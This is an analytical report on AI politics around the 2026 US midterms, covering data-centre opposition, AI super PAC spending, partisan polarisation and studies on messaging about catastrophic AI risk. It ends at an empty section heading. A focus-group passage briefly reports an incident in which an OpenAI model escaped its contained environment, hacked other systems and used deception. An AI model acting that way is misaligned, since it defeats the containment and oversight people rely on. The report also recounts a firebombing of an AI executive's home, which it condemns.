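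These votes mostly took place where a project had already provoked an organised campaign, so 40 out of 41 probably overstates hostility in the average town, though not by much. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Large majorities also opposed one in the CBS exit poll, including most Republicans, who still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar as Buchanan, saw little difference between Republican and Democratic voters in places that passed restrictions.

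None of the 41 measures dealt with how companies train or test their models.

### What the super PACs bought

Super PACs focused on AI had reported spending $72.3 million by November 6, according to Gage, who used a tracker run by the news site Transformer. Super PACs are US campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Industry-aligned groups spent $27.9 million, and the other $44.4 million came from safety groups and groups Gage calls AI populists. The safety groups want binding rules on frontier developers because they fear a catastrophe. The populists care more about who controls the technology, and want to make the industry's donations embarrassing to accept.

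| Group | Who is behind it | What happened to its candidates or targets |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Three Republicans it backed in competitive races lost; a Florida Democrat it backed won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | A pro-AI group that supports Republicans | All three Senate candidates it backed lost |
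| Public First | Anthropic, which gave its non-profit arm $40 million | Four Democrats it backed won; four of the five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | A populist group led partly by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign | All six Republicans it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | Four Republicans and one Democrat it opposed lost |

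Leading the Future also backed winners in safe seats, which the table leaves out, and finished with more than $20 million unspent. It wants a single federal law that preempts state rules. One of the Democrats Public First backed was Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills and will sit in the House of Representatives.

A Democratic wave would by itself have produced nearly all the results in the table, even though they look like a heavy defeat for the industry. The table covers 24 candidates, counting once each the three on whom two groups spent money. A guess that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right about 22 of them. The exceptions were Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who won with Public First's support, and Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat who lost after Guardrails Alliance opposed him. Gomez's defeat is the only one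 of the populists' successes that the wave can't readily explain.

Public First's record is the most informative because it backed candidates of both parties in the same year. If support for AI safety had been a strong advantage, more of its Republicans should have won. Spending could still have moved the vote by a point or two in either direction. Measuring that would require comparing similar districts with and without the money, and these groups did not choose their districts at random. Gage makes a milder version of this point, warning that the effect of the populists' money is hard to separate from the effect of a year in which Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

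The same problem affects a claim in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which rated every member of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost were AI "boosters". The article gives no matching figure for House Republicans who kept their seats. If 87% of them were also boosters, then boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

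Most voters probably heard about data centres from ordinary campaigns. Democratic candidates and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, by Newsweek's count, nearly twice what the AI super PACs spent on everything. It is uncertain whether those advertisements worked. Reason reports an analysis by Dave Vorland in which Democrats who advertised on the issue tended to do worse than those who didn't. Vorland has an interest in that result because he works at the Chamber of Progress, which Saunders places in the centre-left tech-industry coalition in *AIPolitics 18*. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to try the message. Reason's own explanation is that Democrats gained little by attacking data centres because so many Republicans had also turned against them.

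### Bills, jobs and distrust

Opponents of data centres complained about electricity prices, water use and damage to the environment. An AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) found that worry about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year. Candidates then tied data centres to the two issues voters ranked highest, prices and corruption. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Brown won, and CBS News (2026) found that voters who opposed a data centre in their community had backed him. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline" and presenting her as more interested in Trump's projects than in the cost of living.

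Some of the hostility had little to do with bills. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and said nobody worked in them, and some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Mentioning satellite navigation and Netflix didn't help, because participants replied that those services already worked. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years and taking on debt to learn a trade that AI would then take over. He thought voters were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world that was moving faster and slipping out of their control. Persily linked this to an older distrust of technology companies, especially social media platforms, and to AI executives' public warnings, which had reinforced that distrust.

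Catastrophic risk hardly appears in these accounts. Just before the election, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. But they were answering a question a pollster had chosen, and the campaign's best-known advertisements were about money. Voters who feel events are out of control might be receptive to a warning about uncontrollable machines, but Mamo's account does not suggest that many had made the connection themselves.

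A politician can therefore answer most of these complaints without regulating frontier AI. Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 partly by promising to make data centres pay their fair share for electricity, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has promised to tax them more (GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*). Husted himself sponsored a bill to stop households paying for grid upgrades that data centres needed, but it failed. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line against data centres in their campaigns, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

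Restrictions on data-centre construction could still slow frontier AI, because training the largest models takes enormous computing power. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoria might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But a moratorium is a poor substitute for a safety rule, because it affects a hospital's computing as much as a dangerous experiment, companies can build in another country, and it does not require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

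### What the new Congress might do

Public anger about AI may nevertheless lead Congress to pass frontier AI rules. When a moderator asked Mamo how policymakers should respond to workers' fears about AI, he admitted that nobody yet had a robust set of answers. Few voters ask for frontier AI rules, but three states' laws provide a model and members of Congress have drafts ready. Legislators who want to show that they have done something about AI could pass those drafts, which would fit Kingdon's account of how policy is made.

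Hashim (2026), who writes for Transformer, made the most confident forecast the morning after the election, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. He thought that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation had become much more likely. He expected Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 with tough safety standards, compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and a narrower override of state laws. This would go further than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had written June's bipartisan draft. He also thought that Congress might consider making developers strictly liable for harm, even if they had taken reasonable care.

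Hashim's argument rests largely on the number of seats Democrats were likely to win. Early results suggested they would hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 in the House. They would then need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Hashim added that members of Congress would be less afraid of industry super PACs, and that companies preparing for a possible Democratic president in 2028 would soften their opposition.

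Trump's response is the least certain part of the forecast. Hashim thought the defeat might make him more willing to sign a strong bill, but admitted that nothing about him was certain. If Trump vetoed one, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override the veto. Based on the same early results, that would take every Democrat plus 29 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, compared with the four Republican senators needed to send him the bill.

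Democrats may not vote together either. The coalition that won them the midterms agreed in opposing Trump but disagreed about which issues mattered most (Edwards-Levy (2026), *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*). Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expected the party to split because so many different types of Democrat had won, and because voters would judge it in 2028 by whether its AI policies had changed their daily lives. That standard favours action on bills and jobs over rules that prevent catastrophes, because voters do not see the catastrophes that were prevented. Mamo doubted that the country should stop building data centres, since some regions want the investment.

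In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), who has a bill to promote, argued that the result was a mandate for AI guardrails and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Voters did favour guardrails. In late September, 71% said in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) that they preferred candidates who supported stricter ones. But few named AI as their main reason for voting, so it is a stretch to say that they elected Democrats to write AI rules.

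Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, had advised people who wanted AI legislation to prepare for the period just after the midterms, because he expected the next primaries to close the policy window. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and the presidential primaries begin early in 2028, which leaves about a year. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, was more cautious than Hashim. She thought a federal standard and tougher oversight were possible, but did not expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws.

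### How a new issue becomes partisan

Any federal law will need some Republican votes, so its prospects depend on whether AI safety becomes a Democratic cause. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *Policy & Internet*, January 2026) is the most detailed study of how AI bills become associated with a party, and it covers American state legislatures before ChatGPT. It combines a survey of 129 state legislators' offices in 44 states with four case studies of AI regulation enacted between 2019 and 2022.

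They looked for four partisan triggers, meaning features of a debate that prompt legislators to fall back on party positions:

- the definition of the problem, such as secrecy or racial bias
- the policy tool, such as a notice to consumers or a ban
- the stakeholders who take part, such as companies, campaigners or academics
- the policy subsystem that handles the issue, meaning the officials, interest groups and settled ideas that normally deal with a subject such as insurance or policing.

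The case studies cover five legislative decisions, because Illinois amended its law two years after passing it.

| State and year | What the measure did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened documents on software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous support |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers notify applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review interview videos | Support from both parties |
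| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers that chose interviewees solely by AI report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination and report on it | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, and set interim rules | Support from Democrats and some Republicans |

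Idaho shows how much the definition of the problem can matter. The bill's supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased. Opponents answered that these systems had no such bias, or that the existing bail system was the real injustice. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued for transparency instead, saying legislators needed to see inside the "black box". An amendment removed the requirement to show that the software was free from bias, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the rest unanimously. The American Bail Coalition, whose members' business the software threatened, was one of the bill's keenest supporters. Jacobson and colleagues found that industries facing disruption from AI were sometimes useful allies for people who wanted to regulate it.

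In the survey, most legislators in both parties thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed about what to do, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of increasing the government's own expertise in AI. Similarly, the Illinois legislature agreed easily on requiring notice to job applicants but began to divide over a reporting duty, even one without penalties.

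Jacobson and colleagues suspected that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step and Republicans accepted them to avoid stronger ones. One Illinois Democrat objected that merely notifying applicants could give employers cover for using a biased system.

The evidence on stakeholders comes mainly from the two Colorado bills. Fourteen insurance associations, business groups and agents testified against the insurance bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics appeared. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had argued against the insurance bill a year earlier supported the facial recognition bill, although it was stricter. In the survey, Republicans gave companies'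 views much more weight than Democrats did, but both parties were equally willing to listen to academics on specific questions about AI's ethics or security.

Because AI cuts across so many subjects, its supporters and critics can often choose where to have the argument. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", which means deliberately seeking the policy subsystem with the most favourable politics. Advocates do this by changing what a bill is about, rather than by moving it to a friendlier committee or court. A limit on facial recognition could be a bill about privacy, policing, schools or racial justice, and each version would attract different allies and enemies. Advocates have less choice as people come to associate AI with subjects on which the parties already disagree. The researchers thought this process was well under way by 2025, with better coordinated lobbying and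 more disputes over strict rules.

These findings are suggestive at best. Fewer than 2% of the 7,355 legislators whom the researchers emailed took part, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample against 54% of all state legislators. None of the case studies concerned catastrophic risk, and they include only laws that passed, so they leave out any bill that partisan conflict defeated. The two Colorado bills differed in subject, opponents and expert support, so it is impossible to say which difference won over the Republicans.

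Frontier AI rules seem to fit the pattern. California's SB 53 relied mostly on disclosure, the kind of tool that Republicans in the study found easiest to accept, and engineered viruses and loss of control are new problems that neither party has long been associated with. The federal bill that Hashim expects would require government approval before release. Republican support is weakest for this kind of formal regulation with a bigger government role, according to the survey.

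### Where the parties stood in 2026

Newsweek's ratings of Congress suggest that Republicans and Democrats there had not yet divided over most AI issues. The magazine used votes and public statements to score each member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' average scores were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These averages can hide disagreement within each party, and two members with the same safety score may want incompatible laws.

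Data centres divided politicians more than any other subject, although voters largely agreed about them. Trump helped create this difference by writing in August that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Republican voters seem to have ignored him, since most of those in the CBS exit poll opposed having one nearby. Some Republican politicians moved towards their voters' position. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but he lost.

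Neither party had clearly won the public's trust on AI before the vote. In Quinnipiac's poll, independents sided with Democrats on the issue, while a New York Times/Siena poll the same month gave Republicans a small edge. After the election, Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) found the progressive position on AI ahead by double digits among 3,000 midterm voters. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported that battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centres by 21 points. Navigator works for progressives and an environmental group published the data-centre figure, so both had reason to look for a Democratic advantage. The results may also reflect a good year for Democrats across most issues. If the advantage on AI lasts, Democrats will have reason to campaign on it, and Republicans may prefer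 to avoid the subject.

Populists on the left and right have reached similar positions on AI. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent from Vermont, called for a national moratorium on new data centres. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Both distrust the wealthy owners of technology companies and talk about machines replacing workers. Gage found the clearest agreement between the two camps in local votes on data centres.

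This alliance, like the coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws, would block a law more easily than it would write one, because Sanders wants a larger government role in the economy than most of Bannon's followers would accept. The safety groups had also tried to build a Republican wing by backing candidates who shared the populists' suspicion of big technology companies, but nearly all of those candidates lost in November.

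### What happened with climate change

Climate change also began without a clear partisan divide. George H. W. Bush promised during his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Around that time just under half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright's *A Widening Gap* (2008) reported that by 2008 roughly three-quarters of Democrats said this, compared with only about two-fifths of Republicans. The following year only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions.

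All four of Jacobson and colleagues' triggers appear in that history. People first saw the problem as a scientific puzzle and later blamed it on fossil fuels. Proposals expanded from research to treaties and emissions limits, which looked like a tax to many conservatives. Al Gore, a Democratic vice president and then a presidential candidate, became the best-known advocate, while oil and coal companies funded some of the conservative research groups that disputed the science. The issue became part of energy and tax policy, where the parties already disagreed.

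AI might become a partisan issue more slowly than climate change did. Most fossil fuel producers shared an interest in weak rules, though a few oil companies broke with the rest in the late 1990s. The AI industry has put large sums into both sides of the debate over regulation, with Anthropic funding one network and OpenAI's president helping to fund its main opponent. AI safety also has no advocate as famous and as partisan as Gore. Data centres already burden rural Republican districts, whereas the harm from climate change seemed distant to most voters in the 1990s.

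Other factors could make AI divide the parties faster than climate did. Climate took about a decade to divide them, but the party gap over COVID-19 appeared within days of the national emergency, after leaders had given their supporters different accounts of the threat. Wave elections can also remove politicians who might take a middle position. In 2006 and 2008, Democrats defeated Republicans who had supported action on emissions, such as Lincoln Chafee of Rhode Island and Christopher Shays of Connecticut, which left the Republican Party more united against it. The Republicans backed by Public First also lost in a wave year.

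Strong Democratic support for AI safety rules could turn Republican voters against them. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argued that climate coverage had given more prominence to Democratic politicians than to Republican sceptics, and that Republican voters became doubtful partly in reaction to hearing Democrats urge action. If the same happens with AI, a strong bill that Democrats write alone and Trump vetoes could do more to make safety rules a partisan issue than anything in the 2026 campaign. The bills with Republican co-authors, from Obernolte in the House and from Ted Cruz and John Thune in the Senate, would be less likely to provoke that reaction, but so far they have come with preemption of state laws.

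## Do warnings of catastrophe mobilise people or provoke resistance?

Few voters in 2026 connected their complaints about AI with the risk of catastrophe. Advocates of rules to reduce that risk can warn people about it directly or start with harms that people already worry about, such as losing a job. Experiments suggest that warnings of extinction do little to get people to act, but there is much less evidence that they turn people against safety rules.

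### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

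Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second-lowest in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, where they ranked fourth.

This method ranks messages well because respondents cannot call all of them compelling. But it cannot show how many people would act on a message, because respondents must pick a best and a worst even if they would act on all 18 or none. Even the strongest theme may produce little action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw their own job as a political matter, and often thought retraining was up to them.

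Some warnings of catastrophe did better than warnings of extinction. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

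Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the weakness of extinction messages:

- People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make them cling to the beliefs they already hold.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast that AI will improve faster and faster seems unrealistic to them.
- People engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

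They admit that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for them on AI. The first reason looks the weakest. In Many Labs 4 (2022), 21 laboratories tried to reproduce a classic terror management experiment and found little or no effect. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about extinction. In the focus groups on children, participants kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. The third reason fits the ranking better, but so does the simpler explanation that most people think extinction is unlikely.

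### A real incident and a long conversation

People's views of which dangers are likely can change. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which liberal and conservative men and women continuously rated a script as they heard it. The July script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and used deception. Participants who heard this no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

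Engagious called the effect sizable but gave no scores and did not say how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident before, which is consistent with near misses being weak focusing events.

A longer argument can also persuade people who are willing to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Of the attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate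 and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come, and 93% already thought the risk should be a global priority, so the result is weak evidence about people who would never attend such a talk.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics object that talk of extinction helps AI companies by drawing concern away from harms that are already happening, such as biased software and faked pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable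 AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third study, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

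Worrying about one danger from AI therefore does not seem to make people worry less about others. But participants could give every harm a high rating, whereas a newspaper with room for one AI story or a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. The experiments did not test how editors or legislators make such choices.

### When a politician makes the argument

A warning may have a different effect when it comes from a politician. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. It randomly assigned some respondents to read a fictitious political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. An optimistic version promised growth and new jobs, a pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, and a balanced one combined the two.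 A control group of 3,304 read no statement.

Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and gave their reasons. They could also support an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change from the control group in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign any petition |
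|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The statements changed opinions in the expected directions, but none made people more willing to sign a petition. Among respondents who were willing to sign one, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share choosing the balanced petition by 3.9 and 6.1 points respectively. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces both engagement and polarisation. That conclusion does not hold for warnings, because the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign. Respondents who read statements also had to pass a comprehension quiz, so fatigue could explain part of the fall in willingness among those who read the optimistic or balanced statement.

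Only around 3% of the whole sample signed a petition on the website. A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the respondents about two months later found that the groups no longer differed in their policy preferences.

Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why politicians had said so little about AI. Populist parties look for issues that divide people, but respondents who already had a view tended to moderate it when they read the opposing argument. Mainstream parties had trouble winning support for their usual remedies, because the pessimistic statement raised support for redistribution and regulation no more than the optimistic one did. Parties also could not tell who would gain or lose from AI, so they did not know which voters to address.

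That last reason may explain why data centres became a campaign issue two years later, although AI in general had not. Residents near a proposed site know that it may harm them. The experiment did not test how voters would respond to a politician who warned of catastrophe, because all three statements were about the economy.

### Has concern about losing control fallen?

Some campaigners cite a fall in public concern as a sign that warnings of catastrophe have failed. They say the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public engagement with AI, found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

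Seismic's statements do not support the claimed fall. The foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, and its announcement of *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) mentions no fall. Two Seismic employees also helped write the message study by Trippenbach and colleagues, which came out four months later. That study describes concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60%, citing Seismic's survey and one that the British government published in 2023. The 67% probably comes from an older survey by another organisation, and two surveys with different questions or countries cannot establish a trend.

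The choice of which answers to count as concern could alone produce a gap that large. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 American adults polled in summer 2025 were concerned about losing human oversight in the use of AI. That total includes 27% who were only "somewhat concerned". It would have been 58% if it counted only the "very" and "extremely" concerned, and 31% if it counted only the "extremely" concerned.

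Surveys that repeat a question are a better guide, and they show public concern about AI rising. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* found more worry about AI's effects on people's lives and society in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports on surveys that asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Each figure comes from only 300 online respondents and could easily be off by 5 points, but a rise from 7% to 34% is far too large to be sampling error.

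Someone who lists AI as a possible cause of extinction may still not worry about it much. The increase also can't all be attributed to the campaigns. The Observatory, which has tried to raise awareness of the risk for more than five years, suspects that faster progress in AI and the incidents of summer 2026 caused the latest jump.

### Radical flanks

The most extreme members of a movement can change how the public sees everyone else in it, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Extremists may help moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison, or harm them by making the whole cause look dangerous.

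*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when the same movement also contained a group with radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect. But *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements behind them. These results can both be true if an extreme protest makes a moderate group look better and the cause look worse.

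Real news coverage may have milder effects. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compared 2,573 British adults who read a news article about a disruptive environmental protest with 649 who read no article. The environment became more salient to the readers, but part of that increase could come from having just read about the subject, since the comparison group read nothing about it.

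These findings may not carry over to AI, because the public knows few AI safety groups and may not tell moderates from radicals. The best-known protest group, PauseAI, has the radical aim of halting development of the most powerful models, but pursues it through marches and lobbying. PauseAI UK co-organised a march in London in February 2026 that it called the largest ever to focus exclusively on AI's risks. About 300 people came, and the group says that a partner organisation focused on existing harms was equally represented. The evidence from Simpson and colleagues suggests that a group like this would do little to make moderates more popular.

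Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible people warning about AI became prominent in 2023 and 2024. He thinks that their language, which resembled religion or science fiction, and their calls for extreme measures without enough evidence made a backlash and a polarised, gridlocked debate inevitable. American policy did turn against safety rules in 2025, but a new president and heavy industry lobbying could each explain the change. Republicans and Democrats in Congress were also still close on AI safety in 2026, by Newsweek's ratings, which is some evidence against polarisation.

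### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Earlier in the year, he had written online about existential risk from AI.

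He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. The posts do not show that he belonged to the group or that anyone in it knew of a plan. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within 48 hours police arrested two other people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

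Many people who work on AI safety condemned the firebombing, while some people outside the field joked about it or praised the suspect on social media. An article in Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn anger into political action. It also notes that decades of climate activism have led to less violence than one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. One attack cannot show whether warnings increase the risk of violence, particularly when the suspect's motives have not been tested in court.

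Careless language is a separate problem that organisations can address. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

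Six months after the attack, most Democrats and most Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll still wanted stricter regulation. The attack may have made officials or donors warier of groups that talk about extinction, but a poll of voters would not show that.

### What a popular message may leave out

The message that moves people most in a test may not be the most accurate. Advocates who believe that AI could kill everyone have reason to say so even if they would collect more signatures by talking about jobs. Officials need to know which danger a rule is meant to prevent to write it well. Supporters who joined a campaign to protect children may also feel misled if they learn that its organisers were mainly worried about something else.

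Drawing attention to AI through its other harms may produce rules that do not address catastrophic risk. A law that makes chatbots check users' ages does not stop an adult from using one to design a virus, or apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Politicians can easily separate these concerns, as Trump did when he exempted child safety, but not catastrophic risk, from his plan to override state AI laws.

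Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this danger. They hope that public pressure over immediate harms will lead to independent audits, safety tests before release and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. But they accept that the pressure could produce only age limits or symbolic bans unless campaigners push for more.

The climate movement similarly tied immediate harms such as traffic pollution to long-term risk, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. That link was unusually strong because burning less petrol reduces both local pollution and global warming. Retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, by contrast, would not make a dangerous model safer. Pre-release testing could protect children and everyone else, but only if the law requires developers to test for catastrophic abilities as well as harmful conversations.

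Advocates may not need to convince people that extinction is a real risk before asking for such rules. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that participants supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The measures it tested that summer included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch a system off in a crisis. Conservatives were more receptive to these than to "more regulation". Agreeing in a focus group takes little effort, so this does not show that participants would campaign for the measures. But it suggests that advocates could ask for these specific measures and be open about the catastrophic risk that motivates them without losing people who find that risk far-fetched.

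## When does seeking public attention help safety rules, and when does quiet work better?

People who want rules against catastrophic risks disagree about how much public attention to seek. Some think that experts, officials and companies can work out better rules when most voters aren't paying attention. Others think that companies usually get their way when the public isn't watching, and that no government will impose strong rules on a rich industry unless voters demand them. Most of this argument is about AI, though people working on biosecurity have their own reason to be cautious about publicity.

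### The case for quiet

*Seductive Salience* (2026), by Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI politics, makes a detailed case against seeking publicity. Leicht argues that once voters care strongly about some aspect of AI, policy will depend more on the national mood than on the merits of any proposal. If unemployment rises for an unrelated reason, people will blame AI and politicians will respond to that. Politicians also fit new issues to what they already stand for. Bernie Sanders, a lifelong critic of corporations, came to support a pause, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who distrusts large technology companies, became a critic of AI developers.

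This matters most for rules that can do harm if they are slightly wrong, and Leicht thinks frontier AI rules and international treaties may be among them. For example, a law that made it very hard to release a powerful model might lead the developer to use it only internally, where outsiders would know less about it. Leicht would rather the industry and supporters of regulation settle such rules by compromise before voters take an interest. Both sides have money for election campaigns, and he suggests using some of it to keep politicians from raising the subject.

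He does not recommend this for everything. Some issues will become prominent whatever advocates do, and some measures, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, could never pass without strong public demand. For these he recommends preparing proposals in advance for politicians to adopt. He also accepts that publicity works well for blocking policies, as in the fight over preemption.

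In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argued that a mass movement would struggle to change its demands as the technology changed. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4 would be useless today, but supporters often treat a new demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can point to the number of deaths when they change course, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. He also expected more popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies, to take over such a movement.

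Leicht relies on examples, but research on Congress offers his argument some support. In *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), the political scientist Frances Lee found that senators voted more along party lines on issues the president had taken up, including issues that did not usually divide the parties. A president's involvement often coincides with public attention, though the two are not the same.

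### What the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would do

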